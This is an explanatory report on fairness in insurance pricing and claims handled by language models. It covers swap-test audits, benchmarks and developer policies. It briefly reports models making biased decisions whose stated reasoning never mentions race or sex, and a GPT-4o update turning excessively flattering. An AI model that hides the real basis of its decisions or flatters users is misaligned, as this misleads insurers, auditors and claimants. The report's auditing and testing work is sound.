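| Calibration within groups | "Drivers who pay the same should cost the same on average in both groups." | Claims records by group | Across the portfolio, once claims come in |
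| Contractual fairness in claims | "Pay what the policy owes, and question a claim only on evidence about that claim." | The policy and the full file | Mostly in one answer, but unequal delays show only across many claims |

### Leaving the arithmetic to a pricing model

A general language model was trained on a great deal of text about insurance, but not on this insurer's claims. It can produce a plausible number for the expected loss of a construction worker in group A, but it has no data that would lead it to 500. The insurer also can't tell from one driver's record whether the number was right. If every crash costs 10,000, an insurer would need records from about 7,600 drivers with an expected loss of 500 to estimate their average loss to within about 50.

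Developers may also train models to give numbers in a form that suits conversation better than pricing. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. In the October edition, since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told the models to use round numbers for quantities they are uncertain about and not to express uncertainty in percentages unless someone asks. Rounding the unawareness prices of 440 and 660 to the nearest hundred would bring in the same 550,000 but widen the gap between occupations from 220 to 300. An insurer can ask for exact figures, but that only makes the model's guess look more precise.

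A better instruction tells the language model to read the file, extract the permitted rating factors, send them to the insurer's pricing model and quote the result unchanged. An auditor can then check a single quote by comparing it with the pricing model's output. The language model still makes some decisions that affect the premium. If it has to decide whether a joiner who spends most days in a workshop "works in construction", its answer changes the premium by 100 under actuarially fair prices and by 220 under the unawareness price.

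### Generosity one case at a time

An insurer that favours solidarity might tell its model to "go easy on people who can't help being high risks". Suppose two construction workers in group B would each pay 700. One writes movingly about money troubles, and the model takes 100 off. The other only fills in the form and pays full price. They have the same risk and perhaps the same income, so the discount rewards a well-written application.

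Someone also has to pay for the discounts. If the model takes 100 off the premium of each of 200 drivers out of 1,000, the insurer is 20,000 short unless it charges the other 800 an extra 25 each. A model that processes one application at a time can't calculate how many discounts it will give or what they will cost, so the insurer has to set the subsidy in its tariff (the full list of prices) and have the model apply it. Its staff can still make exceptions for hardship, but they need a budget and written criteria.

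The same problem affects demographic parity. No single quote violates it, since a price of 700 for one driver in group B is compatible with equal averages if others in the group pay less. A model that lowered prices whenever it recognised a member of group B would be using the protected trait directly, and nothing in an individual case would show when the averages had become equal. Calibration within groups is even less suitable as an instruction for individual cases, because it can be checked only after the policies have run.

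### Telling a model to ignore a trait

Anti-classification is harder to follow than it looks. An insurer can state it in one sentence and delete the field for sex or race, but an application letter may still mention a husband, and a phone transcript preserves the caller's dialect. A claims handler who removed every such clue might also remove facts that matter to the claim.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how language models respond to clues of this kind in hiring. They added a line to anonymised CVs saying the applicant belonged to a university's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, signalled a black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. Several models favoured the applicants from the historically black institutions, although they were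 instructed not to discriminate. The universities differ in other ways, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, which suggests that race explained much of it.

They also tested four anti-bias instructions on CVs with names that revealed the trait. The instructions ranged from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When a prompt contained little besides the CV and the instruction, the gaps between groups almost disappeared, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added realistic details, including a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in the share of candidates they would interview.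 The gap for Mistral Small, a smaller open model, grew from 2 points to 11.

Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap in the Meta example, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

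Insurers could easily write prompts with similar features, for example by describing the company's values or telling the model to fast-track only the most clear-cut tenth of claims. They can't infer from the hiring results which group would benefit, but the results suggest that an insurer should test the whole prompt it uses and retest it whenever someone adds a paragraph.

Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An insurer that looked for discriminatory remarks in that reasoning would have found none. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a later study of subtle cultural markers in anonymised CVs, compares prompts that do and don't ask for an explanation, because explanations can rationalise a biased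 decision.

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The tests also covered only two races and two sexes, and usually left out the job description. But how well a model behaves on a short, tidy prompt is weak evidence of how it will behave on a 40-page claims file.

### When the model should notice the difference

Even an instruction that works can do harm if it makes a model ignore differences that matter. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research on language models has focused too much on treating groups identically. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating groups alike.

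Researchers built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. One set covers American law and uses 66 situations collected by hand. In one of them, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

They score each model on two measures:

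- Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model makes the right one.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct distinctions divided by the same number plus the distinctions the model draws where it should treat the groups alike.

Suppose a model makes the right distinction on 600 of the 1,000 questions that need one, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treated everyone alike would score zero on difference awareness, however well it did on a conventional bias test.

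In late 2024, Wang and colleagues ran ten models on these questions. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on the conventional tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Adding anti-bias instructions lowered difference awareness in almost every case. With these instructions, some models switched from correctly answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to answering that there was no difference.

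An insurer could run into the same problem with medical files, because the EU's ban on sex-based premiums has an exception for interpreting medical information. A model that applies "ignore the applicant's sex" too broadly could misread a family history of breast cancer. A better instruction would include the exception and specify which country's law applies to each product.

Wang and colleagues found that instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, and they doubt that any single prompt can specify when a distinction is appropriate. They suggest giving models relevant documents for factual questions, which for an insurer could include the underwriting manual and local rules. Their questions didn't cover medical reasons for treating people differently, so an insurer would have to write its own test cases for these.

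### Averaging the answers over the trait

Neither ignoring the trait nor noticing it solves the problem of proxies. The discrimination-free price suggests a third approach, which insurers should treat as a construction to test rather than an established method:

1. Write a version of the customer's file for each group, changing only the trait and the details that signal it.
2. Ask the model for the expected loss in each version, telling it to take the trait into account.
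3. Average the answers, using the same weights for every customer.

In symbols,

price(s) = Σ P\*(d) × m(s_d)

where s is the file, s_d is the version in which the customer belongs to group d, m is the model's estimate and P\*(d) is the fixed weight. For a construction worker, accurate estimates and equal weights give the discrimination-free price of 600.

When the rewriting is perfect, two drivers who differ only in group produce the same pair of files, so they get the same price. But that price can still contain the whole proxy effect. Suppose the model has learned from past claims that construction workers cost 660 on average, and has been trained to ignore group. It will estimate 660 for both versions, so the average is also 660, which is the unawareness price. The method therefore works only if the model is difference-aware, and an anti-bias instruction in the second step could stop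 it from working. The insurer could avoid this by producing the estimates with its own pricing model, fitted with the trait included.

Rewriting a file is also much harder than changing a value in a column. Suppose the rewritten files keep enough clues that swapping the label moves the model only 70% of the way from one group's estimate to the other's. The method then gives different prices to two construction workers who are otherwise identical:

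| Driver's actual group | Estimate as group A | Estimate as group B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 500 | 640 | 570 |
| B | 560 | 700 | 630 |

Changing too much causes a different error. If the rewriter gives a construction worker from group B an office job in the group A version because that seems more natural, the estimates are 400 and 700, and that driver pays 550. A construction worker from group A whose job stays the same in both versions pays 600.

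Some files have no good rewrite. If an applicant's letter describes complications in pregnancy, the version about a man must either omit them or describe something impossible. Omitting them could remove a real medical risk, and replacing them with another illness would require someone to decide which illness is equivalent. In such cases the insurer has to rely instead on a human underwriter and a rule about which medical facts may count.

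Averaging is also unsuitable for claims. If a model values the same hail damage to a roof at 10,000 for one group and 8,000 for the other, at least one valuation is wrong. The insurer should have someone inspect the roof rather than pay the average of 9,000.

Karvonen and Marks tested a related method that works inside the model and so needs no rewritten files. A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about two groups and used the difference to find a direction, u, that indicates group. They then adjusted every internal list v as follows:

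v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how strongly v points towards one group, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about group A typically score 2 and texts about group B score 6, the adjustment sets every text's score to 4. This resembles counting each driver as half a member of group B.

The adjustment cut the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every case and under 1 in most, even when the university was the only clue to race. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

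This is more promising than another paragraph of warnings, but insurers would need access to the model's internals, which in practice means using an open model or getting the developer's help. The adjustment would also hide a patient's sex where it matters medically. Karvonen and Marks tested decisions about whom to interview, so their results don't show that an adjusted model would set a construction worker's premium at 600.

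### Who chooses the conception?

The companies that develop language models leave most of this choice to insurers and the law. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values don't specify whether a construction worker should pay 550 or 700.

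OpenAI's Model Spec instead ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). An insurer that builds an underwriting tool counts as a developer here. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that developers and users can change, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

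That is a reasonable position for a company whose models serve insurers in dozens of legal systems. It also means an insurer can't cite the developer's values as proof that its prices are fair, because the model should quote any lawful price the insurer chooses, whether flat or risk-based. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the highest-ranking rules now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, so the model should not follow an insurer's instruction to break discrimination law.

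The ranking also affects how a model should handle text inside a case file. The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave quoted text and documents no authority to issue instructions, and Mowshowitz finds the ranking essentially unchanged in the new edition. If an adjuster's old note reads "treat claims from this postcode as suspicious", the model should regard it as part of the record, not an instruction. The note could still influence the model's judgment, so the insurer should test for that.

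OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering despite these rules. Developers' rules can also be unclear. An experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog put models in more than 300,000 scenarios where values conflict. In over 70,000 of them, models diverged sharply, with some favouring a value that others opposed. Models broke their developers' rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios with high disagreement. An insurer that asks a model to be fair without defining fairness may therefore get a different conception of it when it changes supplier.

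Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's rules do, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's terms for customers are more specific about insurance. Its *Usage Policy* classes a model's recommendations as high-risk if they concern underwriting or pricing a policy, deciding a claim or medical coverage, or cancelling or refusing to renew a policy. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer's customer must learn that AI was involved. The earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such general exclusion, so it can also cover an underwriting tool that the insurer's customers never see.

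These requirements don't apply when a model applies a fixed formula without exercising judgment about the individual. Quoting a pricing model's output should therefore be exempt, but deciding whether a joiner works in construction might not be. Where the law permits, an insurer may also pay a claim without human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the customer, which rules out reduced payments.

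That asymmetry protects people from automated denials, but not from unequal delays like the ones fraud scores can cause. An insurer could comply with the review rule while its model refers far more of one group's valid claims to a human, and the insurer would notice the disparity only if it compared waiting times across many claims.

Anthropic also bans discriminatory practices based on protected attributes, including race, gender and disability. It doesn't specify in the policy whether an accurate and lawful price difference between men and women counts as discriminatory. Supporters of anti-classification would say that it does, while supporters of actuarial fairness would disagree. An American life insurer should settle this with Anthropic before relying on Claude to apply sex-based prices.

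Insurers have to follow the law where it is stricter than a developer's policy, as Anthropic's policy states. Regulators may also start supervising developers directly. *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review* (Seers, 2026) reports that a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made a non-binding recommendation that it consider whether general models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial regulation. More than a quarter of British consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and few realise that the usual legal protections don't apply.

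## What tests of language models on insurance decisions have found

Most tests of language models on insurance and similar decisions compare a model's answers to two versions of the same case that differ only in a trait such as the claimant's sex. An insurer that tells a model to ignore sex needs this comparison because it can't tell from a single answer whether the model did so.

### How a swap test works

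A swap test gives a model the same case twice with only the protected trait or its signals changed, and compares the answers. For car claims, the steps are:

1. Find everything in a claim file that signals the trait, such as a name, a pronoun or a mention of a husband.
2. Make a second copy with those signals changed and everything else the same, including the damage and the policy.
3. Give each copy to the model separately, using the exact prompt the insurer uses at work.
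4. Record the decision, the amount and anything else that affects the claimant, such as a request for more documents.
5. Repeat this for many claims, then calculate the average gap and how often the decision changed.
6. Run some files again with nothing changed, to see how much the answers vary on their own.

The last step matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model may value the same dent at 1,900 one time and 2,100 the next. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore doesn't require the two answers to match word for word. It requires

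P(h | s_A) = P(h | s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the two versions of the file and h is any feature of the answer that matters, such as its conclusion, recommendation or tone. Each feature must be equally likely whichever version the model reads.

Random variation can easily be mistaken for bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in an earlier draft. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six demographic groups by the difference between two runs of the same case. The ratio was about 2.4, which looked like a substantial disparity, but six random numbers tend to spread out more than two. If a model's valuations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 100, two runs differ by 113 on average, while the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 253. The ratio would therefore be about 2.25 even if the model had no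 bias. The spread across six groups should instead be compared with the spread across six repeat runs.

### What a model can get wrong and still pass

The swap test measures anti-classification, and only for the signals the tester changes. A model that treats "James" and "Mary" alike may still respond differently to a dialect in a phone transcript. In an experiment on choices between pairs of candidates, Rozado (2026) found that deleting the gender field reduced models' slight preference for women but didn't eliminate it, probably because the names still revealed gender.

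In the worked portfolio, a model that quoted the unawareness price would pass perfectly despite the proxy effect. A model that charged everyone 550 would also pass, and so would a model that paid every claimant half of what they were owed under the policy.

### Six models and 1,388 damaged vehicles

The most detailed published swap test on insurance claims is in *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,388 vehicle claims, each with an accident photograph, the vehicle's cost and the limits of the cover. Six models were tested on judging how severe the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

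The gender field was set to male, female, non-binary or not specified. "Not specified" means that the customer didn't disclose a gender, which many insurers' forms allow. The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and whether it included a short account of the accident. That made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models.

For each model, they compared every pair of gender entries under each of the four prompts on each of the three outcomes. That makes 72 comparisons per model, or 432 in total. Some gaps will look significant by chance in a set that large, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. Nine gaps remained:

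| Model | Name shown | Account shown | Entry with the better outcome | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Female | $156.63 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Non-binary | $141.59 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Male | $147.15 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Female | $287.85 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not specified | Non-binary | $241.76 |
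| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Male | Female | $128.22 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | Non-binary | Male | $235.97 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Not specified | Male | $136.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Yes | Non-binary | Not specified | 91.17% eligible against 89.43% |

Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models had no significant gaps. No model had a significant gap in its severity judgments, or when the prompt left out both the name and the account.

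With the fullest prompt, none of the six models treated men and women significantly differently, so an audit limited to that comparison would have passed them all. Huang and colleagues conclude that insurers should test every entry their forms allow and every version of the prompt they use, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. This is good advice even if some of the nine gaps turn out to be due to chance.

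They also estimate that such gaps could shift roughly $200,000 to $950,000 a year at an insurer with 165,000 annual claims, 1–2% of them from people who don't specify a gender. Even the higher figure averages less than $6 per claim across all claims, so the insurer would be unlikely to notice the problem in its accounts.

### How reliable are the nine gaps?

Eight of the nine gaps involve "non-binary" or "not specified", and Huang and colleagues conclude that bias is concentrated in these categories. However, five of the six possible pairs of entries include at least one of them, so if the gaps had fallen at random, an average of 7.5 of the nine would have involved these categories. An audit comparing only male and female entries would miss the eight gaps, but they are weak evidence that models treat these claimants worse or better than others.

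The correction for multiple comparisons can also still let through false positives. The researchers applied it separately to each model and outcome, which gives 18 sets of 24 comparisons. Even if no model reacted to gender, each set would have up to a 5% chance of producing a significant gap, so the whole study could be expected to produce about one. Either the single gap for GPT-5 or the single gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore be due to chance.

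GPT-4o's seven gaps are harder to dismiss, but they aren't all independent, because three of them compare the same set of "not specified" answers with the three other entries. The researchers say their conclusions hold under a stricter correction, which requires a p-value below 0.00208. But by their published figures, three of GPT-4o's gaps miss that threshold, including the only gap between men and women (0.0094) and GPT-4o's only gap without a name (0.0025).

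The names are a more serious problem, because every male claimant was called James, every female claimant Mary, every non-binary claimant Alex and every claimant of unspecified gender Taylor. When the prompt included names, GPT-4o may have been paying more to people called Taylor, whatever the gender field contained. The gaps in favour of "not specified" were no longer significant when the names were removed, which fits that explanation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the two gaps found without names show that the gender field matters by itself. However, one of those gaps is not significant under the stricter correction, and the other is Gemini's isolated result.

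*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, separates the effect of a patient's trait from the effect of the name. One version of each case changes the patient's gender but keeps the name, so a woman called Keisha becomes a man called Keisha. Another changes Keisha to Aaliyah, a name from the same gender and racial group, to measure how much the model reacts to the name alone. A claims audit could use the same method with little extra work.

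The car claims also have no correct payment to compare with, so a gap between two claimants doesn't show whether one was underpaid or the other overpaid. Suppose the true repair bill is 3,000 and the model pays Taylor 288 more than Mary. If it pays Taylor 3,000 and Mary 2,712, it has underpaid Mary. If it pays Taylor 3,288 and Mary 3,000, it has overpaid Taylor, and Mary has received all she was owed under the policy. Both results violate anti-classification, but Mary has a contractual complaint only in the first case.

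The lack of a significant gap doesn't show that a model treats everyone equally. GPT-5's published gap of $136 and its p-value imply a standard error of about $40. At that precision, a 90% confidence interval extends about $65 on either side of the estimate, so even if the measured gap were zero, an equivalence test with a tolerance of $50 would return "insufficient information". Huang and colleagues label three models "broadly fair", but an insurer would need their confidence intervals before relying on that label. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends that auditors state the smallest gap their test could have detected, which would make results like these easier to interpret.

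Newer models have since replaced all six in the study. GPT-5 had one significant gap and its predecessor GPT-4o had seven, but the study didn't test whether the difference between the two models was significant. The findings are therefore more useful for designing audits than for choosing which model to buy.

### Do models apply the policy correctly?

A test of contractual fairness needs claims with known answers. *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) reports three studies, which compared language models with human insurance clerks on standardised exam cases, tested the models for accuracy and bias on simulated cases from four areas of insurance, and compared their assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. The models were almost perfect on simple claims and up to 94% accurate on complex ones involving several people and policies. The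 abstract gives no result for bias. According to Huang and colleagues, the bias test compared only men and women and used a single prompt.

Models did worse on *InsClaimBench* (2026), a newer and harder test containing 3,780 car, property and health claims, with reference answers for each rule, the decision and the amount. Six models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Four human claims experts reviewed a sample of the cases and got about 96% of the amounts right.

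The models were up to 95.5% accurate on individual rules, but a claim involves about 23 rules on average, and the best model got all of them right in only 36.9% of cases. If errors were independent, a model with 95.5% accuracy would get 23 rules right about 35% of the time, so the models' mistakes seem to be spread widely across claims. The experts were slightly less accurate on individual rules, at 94%, but they got every rule right in 92% of cases because their mistakes clustered in a few claims. An insurer that checks a model's answers rule by rule could therefore badly overestimate how many customers it treats correctly.

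*InsClaimBench* also reverses the swap test by changing a fact that should affect the outcome, such as whether the customer disclosed something important, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The benchmark groups its rules into three broader judgments, on eligibility, the cause of the loss and the cover. When one of these judgments should have changed, the model failed to update its answer in 29% to 40% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. Insurers should run both kinds of test, because a model that always gave the same answer would pass any swap test.

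These errors are probably a bigger danger to most claimants than the gender gaps, since even the best model got more than a quarter of the benchmark's payments wrong. The benchmark doesn't vary claimants' traits, so it can't show whether some groups suffer more errors than others. GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models tested, generated the cases, but the experts' high scores suggest that the reference answers are mostly sound.

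### Race, age, disability and dialect

No published audit appears to have varied claimants' race, age, disability or dialect in realistic insurance claim files. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), an early study, came close. It used a language model to write 70 scenarios in which someone needs a yes-or-no decision, with insurance among the example topics, then varied the person's age, race and gender and gave the questions to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. In some settings, the model was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and non-white people, and less likely to favour older people.

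The scenarios had faults. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes five and notes that human raters had seen only 29 of the 70. The analysis counted "yes" as always good for the person concerned, but one question asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently. Insurers could easily make the same mistake. "Should we refer this claim to the fraud team?" and "Should we pay this claim?" need opposite scoring, and an audit that scored them the same way could cancel out a real bias.

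More recent evidence comes only from related tasks. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that score call-centre staff. The models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered questions such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers then changed the employee's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, as well as their manner of speaking and background details. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the answers flipped. Fairness didn't track accuracy, so an insurer can't assume that the most accurate model is the fairest. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

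Information about the employee's past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. A claims file often contains something similar, such as an old note that a customer was "difficult". But a flip rate also includes reversals the model would make when given the same transcript twice, so an auditor has to measure those separately before attributing the rest to bias.

Other studies disagree about who benefits:

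| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) | Hiring, 29 models | Models favoured women and black candidates and penalised disabled candidates |
| Morla and colleagues | Hiring, lending and medical triage, four models | A small effect in hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | Pain treatment, open models | No measurable gap by race or sex |
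| University of Hamburg Business School's *How Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) | Decisions such as job assignments | Models disadvantaged dialect speakers |

The pain study presents its result as a finding about one task, not about the models in general, because it used short cases with clear signals and other researchers have found biases in the same families of models on other tasks. An insurer should treat the other results the same way. They are a good reason to test for disability and dialect bias, but an insurer can't use them to predict what a claims model will do.

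Another weakness of swapping names to signal race is that the names can also signal social class. Morla and colleagues found that the class a model associated with the names in their test tracked the race it associated with them. If a claims model paid less to claimants with one set of names, an auditor couldn't tell whether it was responding to race or to class. Either would be unfair to the claimant, but the insurer might need a different remedy for each.

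### Premiums and underwriting

No published swap test appears to cover language models that quote premiums or accept applicants. The nearest is a check by Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*. Their GLM, mentioned earlier, predicts how often drivers will claim from embeddings of written descriptions. They added one line at a time to the descriptions of 100,000 French policyholders:

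| Line added | Average rise in predicted claims |
|---|---:|
| "Race: White" | 14.6% |
| "Race: Black" | 12.8% |
| "Favourite colour: blue" | 16.1% |
| "Policyholder height: 175 cm" | 20.9% |

The last two rows show that the system reacted to any unfamiliar line. Without them, the results could have looked like evidence that it priced by race. A swap test should compare the two race labels with each other, and that gap is much smaller. If premiums followed the predictions, a price of 500 would become 573 with one label and 564 with the other. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko say that this isn't a study of demographic fairness.

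The instability is still a fairness problem. Adding either race label moved the average prediction more than adding 10 points to the driver's bonus-malus score, the French measure of claims history. A stray remark in an application could therefore affect a price more than some differences in driving record. Insurers can prevent this by giving the model only a fixed set of fields, but they then lose much of the benefit of a model that reads text.

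*Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) reports an audit of Italian car insurance quotes from conventional software, in which the testers changed drivers' birthplace, gender and other details. Drivers born in Naples systematically got higher quotes, while neither men nor women had a consistent advantage. Testers could use the same method on a language model that sells insurance, but they would have to request each quote several times because the answers may vary.

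Exams test whether models know how to price insurance. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 14,430 insurance questions. On the actuarial questions, most scored below 40 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86. *INSEva* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 38,704 Chinese questions. General models averaged more than 80 but scored lower on logical reasoning. Newer models would probably do better on both exams, but even a perfect score would show only that a model knows actuarial methods.

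### Tests that nobody has published

Most conceptions of fairness need tests other than the swap test, and hardly anyone seems to have run these on language models.

| Conception | Test needed | Closest published test on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial fairness | Have the model quote for past policies and compare the quotes with the claims | Blier-Wong and Kusmenko compared predictions with claims, but a GLM made the predictions |
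| Solidarity | Have the model price a whole portfolio under a stated subsidy, then check who pays and whether premiums cover costs | None |
| Anti-classification | Swap the trait and its signals | Gender in vehicle claims; nothing comparable for premiums |
| No proxy discrimination | Compare a factor's effect on quotes with its effect on losses, controlling for group | None |
| Demographic parity | Compare average quotes between groups across a realistic portfolio | None |
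| Conditional demographic parity | Do the same among people with the same legitimate factors | None |
| Calibration within groups | Compare the later claims of people from different groups who got the same quote | None |
| Contractual fairness in claims | Swap traits in claims with a known correct payment | *InsClaimBench* has the payments, and Huang and colleagues have the swaps |

A swap test can't measure demographic parity, because it gives both groups identical files and so removes any difference in their jobs, cars or addresses. A model that quoted the unawareness price would show no gap on the test, even though group B would pay 132 more on average across the worked portfolio.

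Researchers could test for solidarity and parity now, because the tests need only invented customers. For example, they could give a model the portfolio from the worked example and tell it to cap premiums at 600, spread the shortfall equally over group A and break even. The correct prices are 480, 580, 600 and 600. They could then add an emotionally moving letter to one of two otherwise identical applications and see whether the model departs from the tariff.

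Testing for actuarial fairness, proxy discrimination or calibration requires data on real claims, and the last two tests also require knowing which group each customer belongs to. Outside researchers rarely have such data, so insurers or regulators would have to run these tests or give researchers access.

The test of contractual fairness would be the easiest to build. Someone could add several names per group to the *InsClaimBench* cases and check whether models underpay valid claims from some groups more often than from others. The same test could cover delays, which matter in Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn's lawsuit against State Farm. One version of *AgentFairBench* records whether a model requests one more piece of information before it decides. Using that setup for claims would show whether a model requests more paperwork from one group than from another when the losses are identical.
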